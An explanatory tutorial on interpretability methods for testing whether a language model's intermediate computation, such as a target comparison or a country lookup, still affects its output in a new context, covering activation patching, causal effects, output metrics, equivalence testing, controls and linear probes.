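# How to test whether a learned intermediate step still affects the output in a new context

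## What it means for an intermediate step to do work

A neural network often computes other results before it reaches an answer. For example, it may work out which country a city is in and then recall that country's currency. An *intermediate step* is a part of such a computation whose result later parts should use. Researchers can test whether the later parts do use it by changing the result inside the network and checking whether the output changes. They need to repeat the test in contexts other than the one where the network learned the step, because the network may still carry out the step, or write the words that used to accompany it, even though the step no longer affects the answer.

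In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter language model on CountDown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Given 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28, the model writes one attempt after another, marking each miss "(not 28)" and the solution, 40 × 14 / 20, "(this works)". To choose the right mark, the model has to compare the value it has just written with the target. Lee and colleagues found parts of the network on which this comparison depends. They switched off only three of these parts and tested the model on 300 puzzles that it had previously solved and marked correctly. It almost always failed to accept its correct solutions and kept trying, so the comparison affects the model's output on CountDown.

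Suppose the same model now gets word problems, where it must work out the target instead of reading it from the prompt, and it still writes "(this works)" after its solution. Lee and colleagues did not test this, and the outcome is hard to guess. The model might still compare its answer with the target, or training might have left it with a habit of ending any tidy line of arithmetic with those words, whatever the answer. The printed text would be the same in both cases. CountDown is the *old context*, where the model learned the step, and the word problems are the *new context*.

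### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or single digits. At each token position, the network holds a vector of numbers, called an *activation*, and updates it through a stack of layers (36 in the CountDown model). Every layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block. An *attention head* moves information from one token to another by bringing into each position a weighted mixture of information from that position and earlier ones. The feed-forward block works on each position separately.

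Neither of them overwrites the vector. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the update at one position as

z(l) = z(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is what the attention heads of layer l add and m(l) what its feed-forward block adds. The running sum z is the *residual stream*. After the last layer the model converts the sum into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and the scores into probabilities.

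In the CountDown model, Lee and colleagues found that 33 of 576 heads place at least 10% of their attention on the target number when the model has written a correct result. Turning off three heads, all in layer 17, was enough to break the comparison. Later feed-forward blocks contain vectors that raise the scores of words like "success", and most of these vectors became nearly inactive once the three heads were off.

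In a standard transformer, a layer can use only what earlier layers have added. A check in layer 12 therefore cannot directly use a result that first appears in layer 25, either at the same token or at any later one. The result can reach layer 12 only through the text the model writes, because each new token becomes input for the next pass.

Intermediate steps can therefore occur in two places. Some exist only as activations, and finding or changing them requires access to the network's internals. Others appear in the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, where anyone can read, delete or alter them. The CountDown model uses both. It writes the value of each attempt as text, uses its activations to compare that value with the target, and then writes the verdict as text.

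### What can change between contexts

The smallest change to a context is a change in wording. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) put the same task, spotting an error in a one-line addition, into eight sentence templates. One of their models, Phi-3-Mini, averaged about 90% accuracy, with a standard deviation of almost 27 points across templates. The context can also change in its input values (larger numbers, names absent from training), its language, or its difficulty, as when a puzzle has four numbers instead of three. The task can also stay the same while the model changes, either through further training or through replacement by another model. Lee and colleagues repeated their experiment on the base model they had started from and on a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, giving both five worked CountDown examples in the prompt.

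A result from the old context does not show that the step still affects the output in a new one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an experiment inside a network supports a claim about the prompts the experimenter tested. They annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that the wording of roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method had shown. One common pattern was extending a finding from one distribution of inputs to others.

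### Interventions and effects

An *intervention* sets one part of a computation to a chosen value and lets everything after it run as usual. That part no longer depends on whatever normally determines it. To see what an intervention can measure, we can reduce the network to three variables: the input, the intermediate step and the output. The input can affect the output through the step or through a shortcut that bypasses it.

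```
input X ─────► step S ─────► output Y
   │                            ▲
   └───────── shortcut ─────────┘
```

The standard definitions come from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), first presented in 2001. Suppose the attempt misses the target in input x* and hits it in input x. S(x) is the value the step takes on input x, and Y(x, s) is the output when the input is x and the step has the value s. All the effects are differences from the same baseline, Y(x*, S(x*)).

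- The total effect is Y(x, S(x)) − Y(x*, S(x*)). The input changes and everything else follows.
- The natural direct effect is Y(x, S(x*)) − Y(x*, S(x*)). The input changes while the step keeps its old value, so only the shortcut can act.
- The natural indirect effect is Y(x*, S(x)) − Y(x*, S(x*)). The input stays as it was, and the step takes the value it would have had under the new input.

Pearl also defines a controlled direct effect, for which the experimenter fixes the step at one value s under both inputs. In his example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin alters the drug's action. Measuring the natural direct effect requires finding each patient's aspirin intake without the drug, then testing the drug on the same patient at that same intake, which is rarely feasible. Networks avoid this difficulty because the experimenter can rerun the same input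 as often as needed.

Pearl shows that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models. Networks are not linear, so subtracting the direct effect from the total may not give the indirect effect. Let X be 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, let S copy X, and let Y be either 1 when the model writes "(this works)" or a score between 0 and 1 for those words.

| Rule for the output | Total | Direct | Indirect |
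|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 0.3X + 0.7S | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Y = 1 if X or S is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y = 1 only if X and S are both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives the right indirect effect only for the weighted sum. In real models, the direct and indirect effects sometimes add up to roughly the total, but this isn't guaranteed without further assumptions. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), a study of how attention heads carry gender bias, reports such an approximate sum for the most influential heads of GPT-2 small.

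Much work on transformers uses the same three terms but measures effects from a component inside the network rather than from the input. For McGrath and colleagues, for instance, a component's total effect is the change in the output when the component changes and everything after it responds. Its direct effect is the change when all other components are held at their original values, so that only the component's own contribution to the final sum counts. Its indirect effect runs through later components. To interpret a reported "direct effect", one therefore needs to know whether it is measured from the input or from the step.

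### Necessity and sufficiency

A step is *sufficient* for a change in the output if giving it its new value produces the change even when the input stays old, so that Y(x*, S(x)) equals Y(x, S(x)). It is *necessary* if restoring its old value under the new input undoes the change, so that Y(x, S(x*)) differs from Y(x, S(x)). In the table, the step is sufficient but not necessary in the "or" row, and necessary but not sufficient in the "and" row. An experimenter who runs only one of these tests will call the same step decisive or irrelevant depending on which test it is. Joshi and colleagues find this mistake in reports on activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. A report shows that a set of components can shift the output and then calls that set *the* mechanism, though other components might do the same.

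Redundancy makes the problem worse, as when two routes, A and B, each carry the right answer to the output and either one alone is enough.

| Route A | Route B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | correct |
| removed | intact | correct |
| intact | removed | correct |
| removed | removed | wrong |

Removing A alone doesn't change the output, and neither does removing B alone. By the test of necessity, neither does any work, although together they produce the whole answer. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with a standard example from philosophy, in which two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so the breaking doesn't depend on either throw alone.

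It is less clear how often this happens in language models. Mueller notes that no one had yet shown exact, simultaneous redundancy in a large one. Contributions there usually add up, so each has a measurable share. Researchers had already shown *backup*, in which a second route takes over when the first one fails. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of single attention layers in a model with seven billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts about facts, later layers compensated. For layers in the middle of the network, this restored about 70% of the score that the answer had lost, so the final output showed less than a third of the damage.

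### Produced, read, needed

"The model still uses the step" can mean any of three things. The step is *produced* if the network computes its result. It is *read* if later computation responds to that result. It is *needed* if the output gets worse without it.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next. To show that a step is produced, researchers often train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the step's result from activations. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applied probes and patching to vision models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could recover the count with high accuracy from the tokens covering the objects, but patching those tokens no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens flipped the prediction, even though probes recovered little about the count. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs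 a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites work on the human brain with a result similar to the one in the final layer. The category of a seen object was decodable across much of the visual system, but only some of those areas predicted how people categorised it.

A later layer can respond to a step's result, and the output can depend on that layer, without the output depending on the step. This gap between a result being read and being needed is easier to overlook, because dependence seems like it should pass along a chain. Mueller borrows a counterexample in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

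### Five things that can happen after transfer

With these three claims one can list what may have become of a step in a new context.

| In the new context | Produced | Read | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The step is gone | no | no | no |
| It has moved or changed form | yes, elsewhere | yes | yes, but not at the old site |
| It runs and nothing uses it | yes | no | no |
| It has a backup | yes | yes | no |
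| It works as before | yes | yes | yes |

A model can keep writing the text of a step it no longer performs. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows the output of a CountDown model that had to reach 406 from 261, 278, 194 and 229. The model wrote 261 + 278 − 229 + 194 = 406 and stopped. The line looks like a calculation checked against the target, but the expression equals 504, so 406 cannot be the result of evaluating it correctly.

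The same step can sit in different places in two models, as it does in the CountDown model and its base model. In the base model, switching off the wider group of attention heads that look back at the target still disrupted the marking almost every time, at least briefly. Switching off only the three heads of layer 17 disrupted it much less reliably. Lee and colleagues suspect that training strengthened an existing comparison and concentrated it in a few heads. An experimenter who tested only those three heads in the base model would have underestimated a comparison that was still taking place there.

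The clearest example of a model computing a result but not using it comes from Bertolazzi and colleagues. All four of their models, of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, predicted the correct sum every time when completing an equation such as 5 + 8. The researchers then showed them solutions that repeated an error, such as "5 + 8 = 16, thus Jane has 16 apples." Each test pair contained one such solution and one without errors, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged only about 12% of the pairs correctly. It checks solutions using attention heads in the lower and middle layers that compare the two written numbers, which were both 16 in this example. A probe could find the true sum, 13, only in higher layers, too late for the check. When the researchers added the activation from layer 22 back in at layer 1, accuracy on these pairs improved by around 81%. This is better evidence than the probe because it shows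 that the check could use the sum once it was available in time. The problems were all additions of two single digits, so larger models and harder sums may behave differently.

The 14-billion-parameter reasoning model showed backup behavior. With the relevant heads turned off, it usually began by marking a correct solution as a miss, as the small model had, but then wrote, "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." The heads affected what the model wrote next, but it reached the same final verdict without them.

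A correct final answer is possible in every row of the table, so it can't show which row applies. If 90 of 100 attempts in the new context hit the target, a model that writes "(this works)" after every attempt is right 90 times without comparing anything. A shortcut from the input can supply the answer while the step's result goes unused, and a backup can supply it after the step has failed. A wrong answer doesn't show that the step failed either, because a model with a working comparison will still accept a bad solution if the sum being compared is wrong.

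## Setting up a fair comparison between the old and new context

A step can seem to matter in the old context and not in the new one for reasons that have nothing to do with the step. The new questions may be easier, the model may be more confident about them, or the chosen measure may hardly move at high accuracy. An experimenter can rule out most of these explanations by working in a fixed order:

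1. State which value the step computes, and what the output should become if that value changed.
2. Show this effect in the old context, as a positive control.
3. Build matched pairs of inputs in both contexts.
4. Before looking at results from the new context, fix the measure and the size of effect that will count as negligible.
5. Run the comparison on inputs that played no part in finding the step.

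In an invented example, a model answers four-option questions about a city's currency, working out the country as an intermediate step. In the old context the question stands alone, and in the new one it follows a short travel story that mentions the city. If later layers use the country, then replacing France with Japan inside the network should change the answer from the euro to the yen.

The prediction should name the new answer, because almost any kind of damage can change an output but is unlikely to produce that particular answer. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) made such a prediction for each of two contexts. They gave the model Gemma-31B a scrambled order of the weekdays in one context and the normal order in the other, then asked which day comes after a given one. During each run, they replaced the activation at the named day with the activation for a different day.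 Every time, the answer became the day after the substitute in the order given in that context. The day that the other context's order would give came up at about the chance rate of one in seven.

Without a positive control, a failure in the new context could just mean that the experimenter wrote to the wrong layer. The control also needs fresh inputs. Someone who ranks 576 attention heads by their effect and keeps the top three has partly selected for luck, so the effect will tend to shrink on other inputs, even from the same context. An experimenter who measures the old-context effect on the inputs used for the ranking may mistake that shrinkage for a failure to transfer.

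Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, separate exploratory experiments, for finding the components involved, from confirmatory ones, for checking a hypothesis about them. They advise narrow variations between prompts for exploration and a wide range of prompts for confirmation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends holding out whole families of prompts, which is a harder test than holding out random items that share their wording with the rest. David and Fomin fixed the same nine relative depths for every model in advance and reported all of them, so they could not pick a layer by its result. An experimenter who searches the new context for a step that may have moved also needs separate inputs for the search and the final test.

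A test that works in the old context may still fail to detect an effect in the new one. One way to check is to copy the whole residual stream at the last token, after the last layer, from a run about Tokyo into a run about Paris. The model must then give the Tokyo output, the yen, because the final scores at that token depend on no other activations. If it doesn't, there is a mistake in the inputs or the code.

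### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two inputs that differ in the step's value and in as little else as possible. Activation patching copies an activation from the run on one input (the donor run) into the run on the other (the receiving run). The copied activation can also carry other differences between the inputs, so the choice of donor determines what the test can detect.

| Donor city | Country | Expected answer after patching |
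|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | Japan | changes to the yen |
| Rome | Italy | remains the euro |
| Lyon | France | remains the euro |

Only the Tokyo pair can reveal an effect on the answer. With Rome, the step's value changes but the right answer does not, so a test set full of euro countries would make a working step seem to have no effect. Rome and Lyon are useful as controls because a patch from either should not change the answer. Both contexts should use the same pairs of cities. Otherwise, the results may differ only because the model is more accurate on one set of cities.

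Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, show how much the results depend on the pair of prompts being compared. They studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had identified three attention heads that copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", patching one head at a time missed most of these heads. When they changed the first two names instead, almost every variant of the method found all three.

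Zhang and Nanda also compared swapping a name with adding random noise to the vectors that represent it. In ordinary sentences, the three heads placed an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After a swap, they kept this pattern with the two names exchanged, but after noise they placed 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring an earlier group of heads recovered all of the lost logit difference in the swapped sentences but only about half in the noisy ones, because the noise had damaged something besides the information under test. In a comparison of contexts, such damage could be worse in one than in the other, so they recommend swaps wherever suitable tokens of equal length exist.

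*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) accepts a corrupted version of a written step only if its length is within two tokens of the original. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, must also be no more than 1.5 times the original's for arithmetic problems, or 3.5 times for the paper's two other tasks. Using different limits for the old and new contexts would be a mistake, since stranger text could disrupt the output more by itself.

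Before any patching, the model should favor the correct answer on both prompts in a pair. *Beyond Patching* (2026) checks this with the logit of the first prompt's answer minus the logit of the second's, which should be positive on the first prompt and negative on the second. For example, the euro logit minus the yen logit should be positive for Paris and negative for Tokyo, both in the bare question and after the travel story.

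### Choosing the output measure

Accuracy counts correct answers. Logit difference measures how strongly the model favours the correct answer before it converts scores into probabilities, and probability measures this after the conversion. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output distribution of the intact run, P, with that of the altered run, Q, by summing P(t) ln(P(t)/Q(t)) over all possible next tokens t.

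Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the step adds 2 to the logit difference in both contexts. Suppose also that the model is more confident in the new context.

| | Logit difference | Probability of correct answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old context, step intact | 1 | 73% | correct |
| Old context, step removed | −1 | 27% | wrong |
| New context, step intact | 6 | 99.8% | correct |
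| New context, step removed | 4 | 98.2% | correct |

Measured by accuracy, the step determines the answer in the old context and has no effect in the new one. The probability falls by 46 points in the old context and by less than 2 in the new, and the KL divergence is 0.46 against 0.01. Only the logit difference shows that the step contributes equally in both contexts. Heimersheim and Nanda also note that raising a logit by 2 can add 1 or 40 percentage points to the probability, depending on the starting level. They trust the logit difference most because components add their outputs to the residual stream and so have roughly additive effects on the logits.

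A low baseline probability can also hide negative effects. In one experiment by Zhang and Nanda, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03 under the altered prompt, so a head that works against the correct name could lower that probability by at most 0.03. One head known to do this scored −0.022, which did not reach their detection threshold, although they detected it using the logit difference.

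The logit difference can mislead too. Damage that flattens all the scores shrinks the difference, and the absolute drop is larger where the model was more confident. That larger drop might be mistaken for greater reliance on the step. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the correct and wrong answers separately. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does this by reporting the log-probability of each alongside the logit difference. With four options, the logit difference depends on which wrong answer is used, and *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) instead measures how the correct answer's logit changes relative to the mean logit of all four.

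KL divergence can be computed without choosing a wrong answer, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the question, such as a different opening word. It can also fail numerically. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports infinite values for Pythia-160M because rounding had turned some tiny probabilities into exact zeros. The choice of measure sometimes makes little difference. In *Weight Patching* (2026), using KL divergence or similarity between internal vectors identified almost the same components of Llama-3.1-8B on a task called English Capital. Computing several measures takes little extra work, and any disagreement between them is a reason to look at individual items.

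When an answer has several tokens, *Beyond Patching* and Ye and colleagues both score the first one. If the model writes "euro" after a bare question but "The euro" after a travel story, the first token no longer distinguishes the euro from the yen. An experimenter can prevent this by making the model choose a letter from A to D in both contexts.

### Normalising for different baselines

Zhang and Nanda normalise a patching effect by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

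(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

LD is the logit difference, the clean run is the donor and the corrupted run is the receiver. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it closed the whole gap between the two runs. The score makes contexts with different gaps easier to compare, but it measures the relative size of the effect, not its absolute size. In the two-answer example, the step's contribution of 2 is 200% of the original logit difference in the old context and 33% in the new. A report should give both the raw effect and the share.

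Ye and colleagues divide the logit difference by the typical spread of the model's logits to make different models comparable, then express the drop in this difference as a percentage of its original value. The spread is constant for each model and appears in both the numerator and denominator of that percentage, so it cancels. Only the division by the original value makes the models comparable, and the percentage becomes unstable when that value is small.

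Suppose one item's logit difference falls from 4 to 2, and another's rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The average falls from 2.05 to 1.25, so 61% remains. Computing a percentage for each item first gives 50% and 500%, which average 275%.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found the same problem in real data. They retested the circuit that other researchers had proposed for the John-and-Mary task by ablating the rest of the network and measuring how much of the logit difference survived, which the original researchers had reported as 87%. The score rose substantially when they averaged the percentages for each prompt instead of dividing the average logit differences, and a few single prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. The score also depended on the order of the names in the sentence and on what replaced the ablated activations.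 For two results to be comparable, the whole procedure therefore has to be the same in both contexts, not just the logit difference metric that Zhang and Nanda recommend.

Accuracy has its own floor at the guessing rate, which is 25% for the four-option questions. Suppose removing the country step cuts accuracy from 95% to 45% in the old context and from 90% to 88% in the new one. Dividing each loss by the accuracy above chance gives

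old context: (95 − 45) / (95 − 25) = 0.71
new context: (90 − 88) / (90 − 25) = 0.03

The intermediate step accounted for about 71% of the model's above-chance accuracy when questions appeared alone and about 3% when they followed a travel story. The 3% may be indistinguishable from zero, depending on how many items were tested.

### Showing that an effect is negligible

Suppose the invented new-context test had 200 items. The model answered 180 correctly with the step and 176 without it, because removal turned 10 correct answers wrong and 6 wrong answers right. With b broken and c repaired answers among n items, the loss and its standard error are

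loss = (b − c) / n = 4/200 = 0.02
standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n ≈ 0.020

The 95% interval is the loss plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −1.9 to 5.9 percentage points. It contains zero, and an exact test on the 16 changed answers gives a p-value of about 0.45, so the loss is not statistically significant. But the interval also contains 5, so we can't rule out a loss of 5 points.

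A non-significant result cannot show that the step is idle, because a test with too few items can miss a real effect. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* counts a patching effect as significant if its 95% interval excludes zero. This is a reasonable rule for establishing an effect, but showing that there is no effect requires a different test.

*Equivalence testing* puts the burden of proof on the claim that any change is negligible. The experimenter chooses a margin, the largest change that would be negligible, and then tries to reject the hypothesis that the true change is at least that large. With a margin of 5 points, the usual procedure is two one-sided tests, one against a loss of 5 points or more and one against a gain of 5 points or more. Both reject at the 5% level when the 90% interval lies entirely between −5 and 5. Here that interval runs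 from about −1.3 to 5.3, so the experimenter can't conclude that the change is negligible. If the true rates are 5% of answers broken and 3% repaired, the experimenter would need about 550 items for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

The result depends heavily on the margin. A margin of one tenth of the above-chance accuracy would be 6.5 points, and the same 200 items would pass. Anyone who chooses the margin after seeing the data can choose the conclusion. Gains need a limit as well as losses, because a step can affect the output by making it worse. On a logic task, Ye and colleagues found that Gemma-2-9B favoured the right answer more strongly after they corrupted its written reasoning.

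The invented data don't pass the test, but they support the weaker claim that the model relies on the step much less after a travel story, though it may still rely on it a little. The upper end of the 95% interval is 5.9 points, or 0.09 of the above-chance accuracy, compared with 0.71 in the old context.

All these intervals assume that the questions are independent. If the 200 questions are based on only ten stories, the true uncertainty is probably larger, especially since Bertolazzi and colleagues found that changing only the template shifted one model's accuracy substantially. Resampling whole stories instead of single questions gives an interval that better reflects this uncertainty.

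### What is lost by keeping only correct answers

Experimenters often test only the items that the model answers correctly with the step in place, as Lee and colleagues did with their 300 puzzles. Ye and colleagues do this to separate reliance on the written reasoning from general failure at the task. This makes some sense, because if the model never works out the country, the experimenter has no correct value to remove.

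However, the filter biases the result. In the invented data, it leaves 180 items, and 10 of those answers become wrong, so accuracy falls by 5.6 points instead of 2. The 6 repaired answers are no longer counted. Accuracy on the remaining items starts at 100% and can only fall, so even a random disturbance will look like evidence that the step matters.

Lucky guesses add to the bias, especially in the harder context. If the model picks one of four options at random whenever it can't solve a question, about 4% of its correct answers are luck when its accuracy is 90%, and 27% when its accuracy is 55%. Any disturbance could easily change these lucky answers, whether or not it affects the step.

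Filtering for correct answers can also hide a failure. Suppose that after a travel story, the model gets famous cities right by associating them directly with their currencies, but gets obscure cities wrong because the later layers don't use the country. The filter then keeps mostly famous cities, for which removing the step may have had little effect even in the old context. The experimenter would be comparing famous cities in the new context with all cities in the old one.

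The report should give results for all items first, then separately for the cities the model gets right in both contexts. It should also say how many items each filter removed. Ye and colleagues say they keep only correct answers, yet they give a score for Gemma-2-9B on a bracket-matching task where they list its accuracy as 0.0%. Without a count of the items kept, it is hard to know what that score describes.

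### Controls

Removing any three attention heads may lower accuracy a little. To test whether three particular heads are special, an experimenter can also remove random sets of three from the same layers. These should preferably have outputs of similar size, because heads that add almost nothing would make the chosen ones look important by comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that with B random draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 draws are enough for it to fall below 5%. The comparison with random sets is needed in both contexts. If removing random sets after a travel story also breaks about 10 answers and repairs about 6, the changes in the invented data may have nothing to do with the country.

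In patching, the corresponding control is an unrelated value. When David and Fomin replaced a weekday's activation with a random vector of the same length, the network gave the predicted answer at the chance rate of 0.14, compared with 1.00 for the real activation, so the size of the change alone did not explain their result. But a random vector is a fairly weak control because the network would never produce it. The Lyon activation is a stricter control because it comes from a real run and differs in the city but not in the country.

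An experimenter can also write the right value at the wrong token. In David and Fomin's test, this affected the answer only at early layers. If writing the value at the wrong token affects the answer as much as writing it at the right one, the experimenter has not located the step.

Searching for the step can also produce false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper reproduces the problem in an untrained language model with random weights. Across 300 film-review sentences, some of the model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive. In a test of all 576 heads for a step that may have moved, about 29 would pass at the 5% level by chance even if none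 had any effect. Retesting those 29 on fresh inputs would leave one or two.

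## Reading the intermediate result out of the model's activations

In the currency example, a travel story might stop the model from working out the country, or it might stop later layers from using the country once the model has worked it out. Reading the country from the activations helps to tell these cases apart. Researchers mainly do this with linear probes, which they train, and the logit lens, which needs no training.

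### Training a linear probe

To train a probe for the country, an experimenter runs the model on a few hundred questions and records the activation x at one fixed place, such as the last token of the city's name in layer 15. The label for each activation is the city's country. The probe has a learned vector w and a learned number b for every country, and it scores country k as

score(k) = w(k) · x + b(k)

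The probe predicts the country with the highest score. Training adjusts only the probe and leaves the model unchanged. Repeating the procedure at every layer shows at which layers the country can be read from the activations.

The test set should contain cities absent from the training set. Otherwise the probe can learn to map Paris to the label "France", even if the network never computed the country.

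A probe can miss a value that is present in the activations if it assumes the wrong arrangement of values. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) used probes to predict the first digit of the correct sum from Gemma 2 2B's activations at the equals sign in additions such as 327 + 471. A probe with a separate vector for each digit was right more than 90% of the time in late layers, but a probe with a single vector, which outputs one number and rounds it to the nearest digit, did poorly in every layer. The late layers arrange the digits roughly in a circle, so no straight line through the activations runs in order from 0 to 9. Someone who tried only the second probe could have concluded that the model doesn't represent the sum.

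### The logit lens

After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream and multiplies it by a matrix U to get a score for every token. The *logit lens* applies the same operation to the residual stream z(l) after an earlier layer l:

scores(l) = U · norm(z(l))

For the Paris question, "France" might rank near the top at layer 15 and "euro" at the last layer. The country (the "bridge entity" in work on two-step recall) would then be visible without any training.

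The lens is in effect a linear probe whose weights come from the model. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) points out that if the lens is highly accurate, a trained probe could also succeed, but that a probe can succeed where the lens fails. For example, a middle layer may represent France along a direction that later layers use but the output matrix does not. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token, and that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10.

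The lens also works better on some models than on others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens gave no plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of language models. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, adds a correction at each layer that is trained to match the model's final prediction. The correction may therefore bring out "euro" at an earlier layer instead of revealing "France".

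### Testing the same probe in the new context

To compare contexts, the experimenter first trains a probe on the bare questions and tests it on bare questions about unseen cities. The experimenter then applies that probe, without retraining, to questions that follow a travel story. Finally, the experimenter trains a second probe on the travel-story questions, using the same cities and the same number of examples. If the first probe works on the bare questions, there are four possible results.

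| Old probe in new context | New probe in new context | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| succeeds | succeeds | The country is present in much the same form |
| fails | succeeds | The country is present in a changed form, or the new probe relies on some other cue |
| fails | fails | The country is absent, is somewhere else, or has a form that a linear probe can't read |
| succeeds | fails | The country is present, and the new probe probably had too little training data |

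When only the new probe succeeds, two quick checks can help explain why the old one failed. The story may have shifted all the activations by about the same amount. The experimenter can correct for this by subtracting each context's average activation before applying the old probe. The model may also finish computing the country a few layers later than before, so the old probe is worth trying at other layers and tokens.

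A change in form matters because the later layers have the same weights in both contexts. If the model now represents the country along a different direction, those layers may no longer respond to it. But the change could be harmless if the layers never depended on the direction the old probe found.

Sun and colleagues ran a transfer test of this kind with probes that predict whether the model is about to get a sum's first digit wrong. They trained the probes on bare additions and applied them to additions inside worked solutions to word problems. Accuracy was about 85%, almost the same as for probes trained on the word problems themselves. This suggests the relevant information is encoded in the same form in both contexts. However, the new context was quite close to the old one, because the model wrote every step as an equation in a fixed format and the probes always used the activation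 at the equals sign. The test is also less direct than transferring a probe for the sum itself, because these probes output only "right" or "wrong".

The same design works when the model changes instead of the prompt. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed a model through further training on code, using prompts that assign a task to each of several names and then ask for one name's task. A probe trained at the start fell from 86% to 71% accuracy, while probes retrained at each stage fell only to 79%, so about half of the apparent loss came from using an outdated probe. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the remaining fall isn't a clean measure of lost information.

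### What the probe might learn by itself

A probe with enough capacity can learn to produce the right labels even if the network hasn't computed them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this capacity by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and training the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe has to memorise them. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this *control task*. Their results for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, come from the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

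| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe scored 97.3% on the real task and the linear probe scored 97.2%, but the largest probe could memorise nearly everything, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo.

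In the currency example, the control task would give each city a random country. It works only if the same cities appear in training and testing. Holding out whole cities already prevents this kind of memorisation, and accuracy on the control task would then be at chance, because no probe can guess the random label of a city it hasn't seen.

Selectivity is harder to interpret when the contexts differ. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that a plain lookup table, with no learned parameters, solves the control task for every word in the training set. Accuracy on the control task therefore depends on how easily a probe can identify the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes used an untrained model, which confirms that this accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. After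 a travel story, selectivity could rise only because the city is harder to identify. Hewitt and Liang saw something similar between two layers of ELMo. The second layer had slightly lower accuracy than the first, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher, perhaps because it made each word's identity less accessible. Reporting both accuracies is safer than reporting only the difference.

A probe may be computing the intermediate value itself from information about the input, and testing it on random labels doesn't rule this out. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, trained a small transformer to compute the remainder of a² + b after division by 113. A linear probe recovered b² every time, although the calculation doesn't require b². Because b has only 113 possible values, each with one square, a probe that can identify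 b can map it to b².

The simplest control is to train the same probe on the input alone, for instance on the vector for the city's name before the first layer. If that probe predicts the country of unseen cities as well as the layer-15 probe does, the layer-15 result is not evidence that the network carried out the intermediate step. Every city should also appear with the same set of stories. Otherwise, if the story about Paris mentions the Seine, a probe may predict France from the river.

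Sun and colleagues checked whether their probes were adding the input numbers themselves. The probes could read the digits of both numbers at layer 5 with 88% to 100% accuracy, but they could read the sum only in much later layers. If the probes had been doing the addition, they should have managed it at layer 5 too. Ravulapalli and Chadha got a less favourable result on a task that requires tracking the changing contents of boxes. Their probes recovered the initial contents 54% to 87% of the time but the current contents at most 29% of the time, so they mostly picked up what the prompt had stated rather than the updated result.

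### Scores on the questions the model gets wrong

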